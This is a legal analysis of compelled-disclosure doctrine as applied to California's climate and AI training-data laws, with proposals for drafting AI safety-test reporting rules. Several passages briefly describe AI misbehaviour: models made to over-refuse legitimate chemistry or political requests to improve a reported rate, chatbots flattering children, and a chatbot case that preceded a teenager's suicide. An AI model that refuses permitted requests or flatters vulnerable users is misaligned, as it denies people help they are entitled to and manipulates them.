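Several business groups, led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, sued in 2024. The trial judge, Otis Wright, refused to block either law. In a brief order, the Ninth Circuit (2025) then blocked SB 261, but not SB 253, while it considered the appeal. Its ruling a year later went the same way, except for Scope 3:

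| Required disclosure | Commercial speech? | Test applied | Likely constitutional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys (Scopes 1 and 2) | Yes | Intermediate scrutiny | Yes |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others (Scope 3) | No | Strict scrutiny | No |
| Financial risks from climate change (SB 261) | No | Strict scrutiny | No |

#### A company's own emissions

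The business groups argued that none of this was commercial speech. In a heading of its *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph* (2025), which uses the case's earlier name, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that SB 253's disclosures don't concern a product or service on offer. That is true, because a customer can buy bread without knowing how much gas the ovens burned.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, answered that the disclosures matter to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her comparison of emissions disclosures to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal lower returns. She also stressed that companies had to report only facts about their own operations. They didn't have to accept blame or endorse California's climate policies.

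The court then applied intermediate scrutiny. It accepted that California had a substantial interest in informing investors and reducing emissions, and it credited studies in which mandatory reporting of Scope 1 and 2 emissions cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. Because the law passed this stricter test, the court did not decide whether the lenient one applied.

California also claimed that the reports would prevent misleading speech. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court rejected this because the state hadn't shown that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people. The narrowest view of the lenient test limits it to correcting deception, so under that view California could not have relied on it without such evidence. The state's other two interests were enough under intermediate scrutiny.

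#### Emissions by other companies

By contrast, the court found that Scope 3 emissions come from other people's conduct and are too loosely connected to the reporting company's own operations and transactions for disclosures about them to count as commercial speech.

A bakery chain doesn't know how much fuel each of its farmers uses, so to report Scope 3 emissions it would have to collect figures from its suppliers or use estimates such as industry averages. Applying strict scrutiny, the court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify making companies report when California could encourage voluntary reports or produce estimates itself. It also found the information too remote from investors' decisions, and the state hadn't provided evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

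The choice of test affected how the court treated state estimates. The business groups had argued that California should estimate companies' own emissions instead of making them report. The court rejected that argument for Scopes 1 and 2, but counted state estimates as a less burdensome alternative for Scope 3. California also had better evidence for Scopes 1 and 2, so the test wasn't the only difference.

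#### Forward-looking judgements

SB 261 failed for another reason. Its climate-risk reports require a company to predict the future as well as report facts it can look up, such as how much gas it burned last year. As Morrison Foerster explains, companies would have to judge the effects of possible legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, then explain how climate change should influence their business plans.

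Compare two statements that a bakery chain might make:

- "Our ovens burned 3 million cubic metres of gas last year."
- "We expect a carbon tax to reduce our profits within ten years, so we should replace our gas ovens."

An auditor could check the first against the company's gas bills. The second combines a forecast about politics with an opinion about what the company ought to do. The court considered such judgements subjective and value-laden, and it objected to the state making companies express them on a politically contested subject within a framework the state had chosen.

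It is hard to tell from these reasons whether the court objected more to the required prediction or to the politically contested subject. The court probably didn't intend to bar all required predictions, because that would threaten a large part of securities law, which already makes American public companies tell investors about risks to their future profits. A required forecast on a subject that wasn't politically contested might survive, but a company challenging it could quote much of this opinion in its favour. It is therefore uncertain whether a requirement that AI developers publish risk assessments would survive.

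The court applied strict scrutiny and found that California could instead encourage companies to disclose their climate risks voluntarily, or could regulate emissions directly.

#### The dissent

Judge Mark Bennett, who also sat on the *X Corp.* panel, would have blocked all of SB 253. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he argued that emissions reports don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful.

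Bennett's objection is serious because investors might find almost anything useful, including a chief executive's health or political opinions. If usefulness were enough, the government could demand nearly any statement from a company under the easier tests. The majority limited this danger by requiring the information to be factual and to concern the company's own operations, but the state could still demand a lot of information that has little to do with selling anything. The objection would be weaker against a law about a product's performance, since that information would concern what the customer was buying.

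#### What happens next

The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court, which must decide whether Scope 3 can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the reports on companies' own emissions could be blocked too, even though the appeals court found them likely constitutional. The law contains a clause stating that the rest should survive if one part fails, which helps California. The first reports on Scopes 1 and 2 were due on 10 November, the day after the ruling.

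Either side had until 23 November to ask for a rehearing, unless the court extended the deadline. The Dispute Index's page on the case, updated that day, still listed a rehearing only as a possibility. The Supreme Court could also take the case, and the split between the judges makes further review more likely.

### AI training data: *xAI v. Bonta*

AB 2013, the California law that drew vague descriptions of training data from OpenAI and Google, applies to developers of generative AI. Among other things, a developer's summary must cover:

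- the general sources and characteristics of the data;
- how the data relate to the system's intended purpose;
- the approximate amount of data, which can be a range or an estimate;
- whether the data include copyrighted or licensed material;
- whether they include information about people or consumers;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that the law also covers models released since 2022, even those no longer in regular use. The law exempts models used solely for cybersecurity or flying aircraft, and those developed exclusively for national security and available only to federal agencies.

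xAI sued in the federal court for the Central District of California on 29 December 2025. In its motion for a preliminary injunction, xAI (2026) asked the court to stop the attorney general, Rob Bonta, from enforcing the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March.

#### Judge Bernal's ruling

Bernal started from the position that a law requiring public disclosure faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He concluded that the speech in this case probably was commercial, because the summaries would help customers compare AI models. xAI claimed that the law was really meant to root out bias in training data, but Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support this.

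He then had to choose between the two easier tests. He suggested he might be inclined to find the summaries purely factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the lenient test because the case was so far from the misleading advertising in *Zauderer*.

The hardest question under *Central Hudson* was whether the law demanded more than it needed to. Bernal thought it was too early to tell, and because xAI had to show that it was likely to win, he ruled against it at this stage. But he warned that the company had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later, even if the appeals court upheld his ruling. His decision kept the law in force without settling whether it is constitutional.

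AB 2013 may be harder to defend where it covers old models. A summary of training data can help customers choose between current products, but it does much less for them when it describes a 2022 model that hardly anyone uses. xAI could therefore argue that this part of the law goes further than necessary. California could reply that the summaries are short and that researchers still study older models, but helping researchers is a different interest from helping customers, which is the interest that made the speech commercial.

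xAI also claimed that the law would take its property without compensation by exposing trade secrets. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, Bernal found this claim too general, because the company hadn't identified any unique dataset or process that disclosure would destroy. He added that a company could sue for compensation if a real loss occurred. A developer that wants to use this argument against another disclosure law will need to be more specific about what it would lose.

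#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case is No. 26-1591, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). The company called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief, as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that AB 2013 requires facts that help people choose between models. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes its description of these disclosures as "classic commercial speech".

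Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November, nine days after the climate ruling. They seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited the court's decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug pricing and climate change, according to Atkins (2026) in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The panel doesn't appear to have ruled yet. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their votes, because judges often test arguments they end up accepting.

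The climate ruling probably helps California more than it helps xAI. Training-data summaries are more like Scope 1 and 2 emissions reports than SB 261's risk reports, because they describe what a company has already done. xAI might compare them to Scope 3 reports, since much training data comes from other people, but an AI developer chooses its training data and should have records of what it used, whereas a bakery chain doesn't control how its suppliers grow wheat. The summaries also concern the product on sale, so they are more closely tied to a transaction than emissions reports are.

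### What the courts have not decided

So far, the courts in the climate and training-data cases have decided only whether to block the laws temporarily. At this stage, a court estimates who is likely to win, usually before both sides have gathered all their evidence, so either estimate could turn out to be wrong.

New evidence could change some of the results. California lost on Scope 3 partly because it had no evidence that reporting reduces emissions, and it can now look for some. xAI could show that preparing the summaries is unusually expensive, or that they reveal more to competitors than California expects. Evidence is less likely to save SB 261, since the court's main objection was to the kind of statement the law requires.

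Neither case has settled whether the lenient test applies to disclosures that don't correct misleading advertising. Bernal declined to use it, and the majority in *Sanchez* left the question open. A legislature drafting a disclosure law would be wise to assume that the law will face at least intermediate scrutiny, and to collect evidence in advance that the disclosure works. Sokhansanj and Arnold also advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, connect those facts to the product and its users, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue.

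The Supreme Court could change all of these rules, perhaps in a case unrelated to technology. *NIFLA* was about abortion, but eight years later it still affects what a state can require on weedkiller labels. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, so judges there could take a different view of those states' AI laws.

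## Can disclosure be separated from regulating what models say?

Disclosure can probably be separated from regulating what models say for most weapons and cyber tests. A developer that has to publish its model's score on a hacking test can do so without changing any of the model's answers. Separating the two is much harder for refusals on political topics, because the state would first have to decide which answers to count. Risk assessments are the most uncertain case, since they mix facts about a product with predictions.

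No court seems to have ruled on a duty to publish safety tests. The closest dispute is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad First Amendment victory for xAI could also undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, thinks xAI's chances are "probably pretty low" but says a loss for California would rule out a whole approach to regulation.

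### The argument that a test result is only a fact

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined. A cereal company that has to print the amount of sugar on the box can still use any recipe it likes. The brief argues that developers write the summaries in their own words, can add any context they want, and don't have to repeat a government message or express a belief.

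xAI objects that it has no commercial reason to publish the information and would rather not. LASST replies that this is true of most required disclosures. It also noticed that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients at a hearing, when they were arguing that the data were trade secrets.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports California. *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* summarises the institute's view that governments should have substantial leeway to require disclosure of accurate and useful information about commercial products. Its support shows that not all free-speech advocates see disclosure laws as a threat to free speech.

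The argument is probably stronger for safety tests than for training data. A test score describes how the product performs, which matters more to most customers than what went into it. xAI made a similar point in its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), telling the court that reports from people who test AI models are "far more useful to consumers than raw data" and that it publishes model cards for this reason. It also complained that AB 2013 doesn't make developers warn the public about risks. A state defending a duty to publish test results could quote both statements. xAI could reply that no law is necessary if companies already publish model cards voluntarily, but its card for Grok 4 came out about six weeks after the model.

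### The argument that naming a harm changes the answers

xAI denies that facts get an automatic pass. It cites *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a law that made professional fundraisers tell donors what percentage of the money reached charity. That percentage was as factual as any test score. But the Court treated appeals for charity as fully protected speech, and a subscription to a chatbot is an ordinary commercial product, so the comparison only goes so far.

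xAI's other argument is about outputs. A model's answers depend on its training data, so the company claims that making developers reveal their data is an indirect attempt to influence the views their models express. It adds that developers might drop datasets that they fear California would consider biased.

Judge Bernal rejected this argument in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints his reasons. He found nothing in the law's text that suggested an attempt to change outputs, and the language about bias that xAI quoted came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, not from a legislator. Bernal saw nothing political in a customer wanting to know whether a model had learned from certain medical data. Some customers might avoid a model because they thought its data were politically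 biased, but he thought they were entitled to.

His answer works for AB 2013, which doesn't ask about bias, but it would work less well for a law that named a harm in the model's answers. If a state made developers publish the share of requests for "election misinformation" that their models refuse, officials would have to define the term. A developer that reported 40% could expect bad headlines and perhaps a letter from the attorney general. The obvious way to raise the figure would be to make the model refuse more political requests, even though the law didn't require that.

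Free-speech advocates had similar worries about AB 587, the social media reporting law that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The civil liberties group FIRE supported X in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2024). Technology & Marketing Law Blog goes further than the court did and sees "serious constitutional defects" even in the duty to publish terms of service, which X hadn't challenged on appeal. If that view prevailed, a law requiring AI companies to publish their existing rules on refusals could be unconstitutional too.

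The way states defend disclosure laws makes the problem worse. In its November 2026 climate ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a requirement that companies report their own emissions, partly because studies showed that such reports cut emissions. If a state produced similar evidence that reports on political refusals had changed models' answers, it would be proving its opponents' case that the law regulates what models say. The state could instead defend the law as a way to inform customers, which doesn't depend on changing models' answers, but it would then need evidence that customers use the information.

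Pressure to change answers is less troubling when the subject is nerve agents, because few people claim a right to instructions for making them. But it can still do harm, because a developer could raise its refusal rate for chemistry questions by refusing to answer pharmacists. Requiring developers to report their over-refusal rate as well would reduce this pressure and help a state show that it wasn't trying to suppress legitimate answers.

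### Why it may depend on the question

Sokhansanj and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argue that the answer varies between transparency laws. They think a training-data law is easier to defend when it asks developers where their data came from than when it asks them to assess the data for possible bias. They suggest that the same principle applies to other kinds of AI transparency.

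Applied to safety tests, it would separate questions like these:

- "How many of the 500 requests about biological weapons did the model refuse?"
- "Does the model refuse the right requests about biological weapons?"

This distinction is more persuasive than a blanket yes or no, but it isn't always clear-cut. To answer the first question, a grader has to decide whether a partial answer counts as a refusal. Emissions reports also rely on conventions, such as how to convert cubic metres of gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the Ninth Circuit still treated them as factual. Whether a disclosure is factual seems to depend on whether the choice behind it is technical, such as how to score a partial refusal, or political, such as which claims about immigration count as misinformation.

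### Is a model's output protected speech?

The dispute about disclosure depends partly on whether the First Amendment protects a model's output, an older question that courts have barely begun to answer.

The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI in 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with its characters. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, because the company hadn't explained why words generated by a language model should count as speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will decide the question here.

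FIRE argued in the Garcia case that a chatbot's output reflects choices by people. In *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, FIRE lists training data selection, fine-tuning, system prompts and filters as expressive choices that the First Amendment protects. It warns that if outputs weren't speech, officials could decide what ideas people get from AI. The counterargument is that a developer doesn't choose or even foresee most individual answers, so an answer may express nobody's view. Each argument seems right about some outputs. A developer that trains its model to decline political endorsements has made a deliberate choice about what the model says, but it probably has no message to convey when the model invents a legal citation.

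Whether chatbot output is protected speech matters a lot for laws that restrict outputs directly. From July 2027, for example, California's SB 1119 will prohibit companion chatbots from using "excessive praise or flattery" with children. If a chatbot's flattery is protected speech, the state will need a very good reason to restrict it.

Whether model outputs are speech matters less for disclosure because a report is separate speech by the company. The First Amendment applies to a law that requires a label on bread, for example, even though bread isn't speech. Developers could therefore challenge a duty to report on outputs even if courts decided that outputs weren't speech. Some reporting duties would also survive a decision that outputs were speech. Newspaper companies, for instance, have to file accounts with financial regulators, although the government can't tell them what to print.

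Legal protection for model outputs as speech would affect reports on refusals the most. If training a model to refuse is an editorial choice, requiring a report on refusals begins to resemble requiring a newspaper to explain which letters it rejected. Such protection would make little difference to most cyber tests, because testers record the model's actions, such as stealing a password and taking over a test computer, even though the model produces text along the way.

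### Applying the climate ruling to safety tests

The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling is the best available guide to how a court might treat each kind of result. The comparisons below are inferences, because the judges weren't considering AI and the ruling is preliminary.

| Test result | Closest disclosure in earlier cases | How a court might see it |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN and cyber scores | A company's own emissions (upheld) | A factual report |
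| Refusals of weapons requests | A company's own emissions (upheld) | A factual report, if the developer uses its own grading rules |
| Refusals on political topics | Social media reports under AB 587 (blocked) | A compelled judgement |
| Known jailbreaks | A company's own emissions (upheld) | Factual for the number, dates and fixes; a judgement for severity |
| Catastrophic-risk assessments | Climate-risk reports under SB 261 (blocked) | Mostly a compelled judgement, though tied to the company's own product |

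#### CBRN and cyber scores

A developer can look up the score from a test of its own model, so a law could require it to report that score, along with the number of attempts, the error margin and the human baseline. Requiring a statement that the model offers "significant uplift" would be riskier, because someone has to decide what is significant.

The state's case is weakest on capability tests, because they usually run with safeguards reduced or removed. A challenger could argue that the scores describe a version of the model nobody can buy, and so have too little to do with a commercial transaction. The state could answer that the product still has the capability and could reveal it if the safeguards fail, which business customers, insurers and investors have reason to care about. Judge Bennett, who dissented on emissions reports, would probably not accept usefulness to investors as enough.

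A requirement to estimate how many criminals could use the model to attack a hospital would be harder to defend. It would resemble the blocked requirement to report other companies' emissions, because developers know even less about criminals than a company knows about its suppliers.

#### Refusals

Requiring developers to report refusals of clear weapons requests should be fairly safe, because almost nobody thinks a model should help a stranger make a nerve agent. The risk of regulating what models say grows as the law extends to disputed cases, such as advice on injecting drugs more safely. A state that told graders to count such advice as a failure would be taking a side on drug policy.

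Requiring developers to report political refusals is much riskier legally. A law requiring refusal rates for hate speech or misinformation would have the same flaw that Smith (2024) found in the social media reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, because the state would again be naming the controversial categories. A required test of political balance would also be open to challenge. Anthropic can choose the pairs of opposing requests for its own tests, but a state that chose them for every developer would be defining political neutrality.

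A narrower requirement might survive. The court left room for laws on existing moderation policies, so a state could perhaps require a developer to publish any rules it already has on political requests.

#### Known jailbreaks

The date a developer learned of a jailbreak, whether it has fixed the problem and the results of any retest are all facts about its product. Outsiders find many jailbreaks, but the flaw is in the developer's own model and the developer can reproduce it. If a developer compared this duty to the blocked reports on other companies' emissions, the comparison would therefore be weak.

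Rating a jailbreak's severity, however, requires judgement, as the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak showed. A law that made companies use an official severity scale would force them to express that judgement in the government's terms. The law could instead require a company to publish its own rating if it had made one.

#### Catastrophic-risk assessments

These assessments look most like the climate-risk reports that the court blocked. The majority objected that SB 261 would make companies "answer a speculative and contested policy question", as quoted by WilmerHale. Predicting whether a model will contribute to mass deaths is also speculative, and politicians and AI companies publicly disagree about how serious such risks are.

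There are also good reasons to treat climate-risk reports and AI risk assessments differently. The former cover outside events such as future taxes and floods, whereas the latter cover what the company's own product might do. Companies routinely have to warn buyers about products that could injure them. But most people at risk from a biological weapon aren't the developer's customers, so a state would have to explain why an assessment of that danger counts as commercial speech.

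### Does SB 53 ask for facts or judgements?

SB 53 asks for both. The release date, the supported languages and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement are plainly facts. Incident reports also describe past events, although a developer may have to judge whether an event qualifies.

The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because California defines catastrophic risk and a developer has to say something about that risk to comply. A challenger would compare the summaries to the reports on risks to children that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

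California could reply that SB 53 requires each developer to summarise assessments it made under its own framework, using its own thresholds. A statement like "We ran these four tests, and the model stayed below our limit" reports a past decision without endorsing the state's views. Unlike the social media and children's laws, the summary requirement also doesn't make a developer judge other people's speech.

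That reply is weakened by the fact that California requires developers to write the framework as well as publish it. A developer that never wanted one could say that the state forced it to form an opinion and then to publish it. This complaint would be more convincing from a newcomer, since most of the largest developers had safety policies before SB 53 took effect.

The factual items would therefore probably survive a challenge, but it is unclear whether the summaries would. The ban on misleading statements is probably safer than the summaries, because it doesn't make anyone speak and governments have long been able to punish false commercial claims.

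SB 53 is vague enough to let developers choose their own tests and wording, which helps the law in court because it keeps the state's views out of the reports. But the vagueness also means that the "results" of a risk assessment can be a bare conclusion such as "low risk", which is the kind of statement that is hardest to compel legally. If California required a list of specific facts instead of summaries, the law would be more useful to readers and easier to defend.

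### What the federal government does

The Trump administration has used disclosure to influence model outputs while attacking some state disclosure laws as unconstitutional. Two executive orders show how these positions fit together.

#### Disclosure as proof of neutrality

In July 2025, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires the large language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such ideology.

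The order lets a vendor meet the duty to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. It also says agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where they can. In December 2025, the White House budget office followed up by requiring agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. A vendor that breaks the neutrality terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

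Disclosure and control of outputs are partly separate here, because a vendor can keep an ideological judgement in its model if it tells the agency about it. But the government has also said which ideas it dislikes, and the vendor knows that the official reading its documents can end the contract. A cautious company might therefore remove the judgement instead of disclosing it. xAI accused California of applying the same pressure through AB 2013, but here the government has stated its preferences more clearly and government money is at stake.

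The government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator. An agency can insist on neutral summaries of tax law, just as it can tell a contractor what to put in a leaflet. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't use a funding condition to make organisations adopt its views outside the work it paid for. A condition that covers only the model an agency uses is therefore legally safer than one that covers the vendor's public products. In practice the two conditions may have similar effects, because a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for the government.

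#### The order against state laws

Trump's December 2025 order, which set up the Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, also required the Commerce Department to identify the state laws it considered most burdensome. The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment.

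The order treats forcing changes to outputs and compelling disclosure as two different problems, so it gives little support to the idea that they can't be separated. It claims only that some disclosure laws may be unconstitutional, and courts will decide which ones. SB 53 doesn't require developers to change truthful answers, so any challenge to its reporting requirements would have to rest mainly on the objection to compelled disclosure.

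The administration doesn't oppose all reporting by AI companies either. In the same order, Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft also combined a national disclosure standard with overriding state laws, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This part of the dispute is about whether the federal government or the states should require the reports. Making the requirement federal wouldn't help it in court, though, because the First Amendment limits Congress and federal agencies as well as the states.

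### How to draft a disclosure law

A legislature can avoid much of the constitutional risk by choosing its questions carefully. These are examples of wording that asks for a judgement, with a factual alternative:

| Riskier wording | Safer wording |
|---|---|
| "State whether the model gives significant help with biological weapons." | "For each biology test, give the model version, the score, the error margin and any baseline." |
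| "Explain how the model addresses political misinformation." | "Publish any rules you already have on political requests." |
| "Rate the danger of each known jailbreak." | "Give the date you learned of each serious jailbreak under your own definition, and the result of any retest." |
| "Assess the likelihood of a catastrophe." | "State any threshold you set before testing, and whether the model crossed it." |

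The drawback of the safer wording is that a law limited to facts wouldn't require developers to explain how they got from their scores to the decision to release a model. A government institute could partly make up for this by writing its own risk assessment from the published facts. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but it doesn't stop the government from giving its own opinion. Developers could also keep publishing their reasoning voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now.

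#### The developer's own categories

Letting developers use their own definitions keeps the state out of contested questions, but it makes results harder to compare and lets a company choose a definition that makes its results look good. As a reasonable compromise, the state could standardise technical details, such as how to calculate an error margin, and let developers define contested terms as long as they publish the definitions they used.

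Basing the form on the NIST framework wouldn't solve the problem by itself. According to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), SB 261 based its climate-risk reports on an outside framework, from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, and the court still found the reports too subjective. In a NIST-based form, the test results under Measure would be easier to defend than the release decision and the reasons for it under Manage. A legislature could put these two requirements in separate sections and state that each should remain in force if the other is struck down. A court that blocked the Manage requirement would then be less likely to block the test results too.

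#### Confidential filing

A law could send sensitive results to a regulator instead of the public. It would still face First Amendment review, as the ruling on California's children's code showed, but it could be easier to defend because it would reduce the burden on developers and the public pressure to change a model's answers. It would also help protect trade secrets. Oregon's drug-pricing law, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in 2025, takes an intermediate approach by requiring companies to report to a state agency, which publishes the information unless it is a trade secret.

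Confidential filing also makes it easier for an official who dislikes a model's political answers to pressure the developer privately. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials can't coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf, but a developer would have to be willing to sue to enforce that rule. The law could limit the filings to weapons, cyber and similar tests, and require the agency to keep a public record of any changes it asked for.

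#### Procurement conditions

A state could also require safety reports only from companies that sell AI to its agencies. This would be easier to defend than a requirement for all developers, because a company that objected could decline the contract. The state should require test results for the product it is buying, without requiring the model to give particular political answers.

The main drawback of such a condition is that it would miss developers that sell only to private customers or decide a state contract isn't worth the trouble. It would work best as an early trial of a reporting form, since an agency can change its contract terms much faster than a legislature can amend a law.
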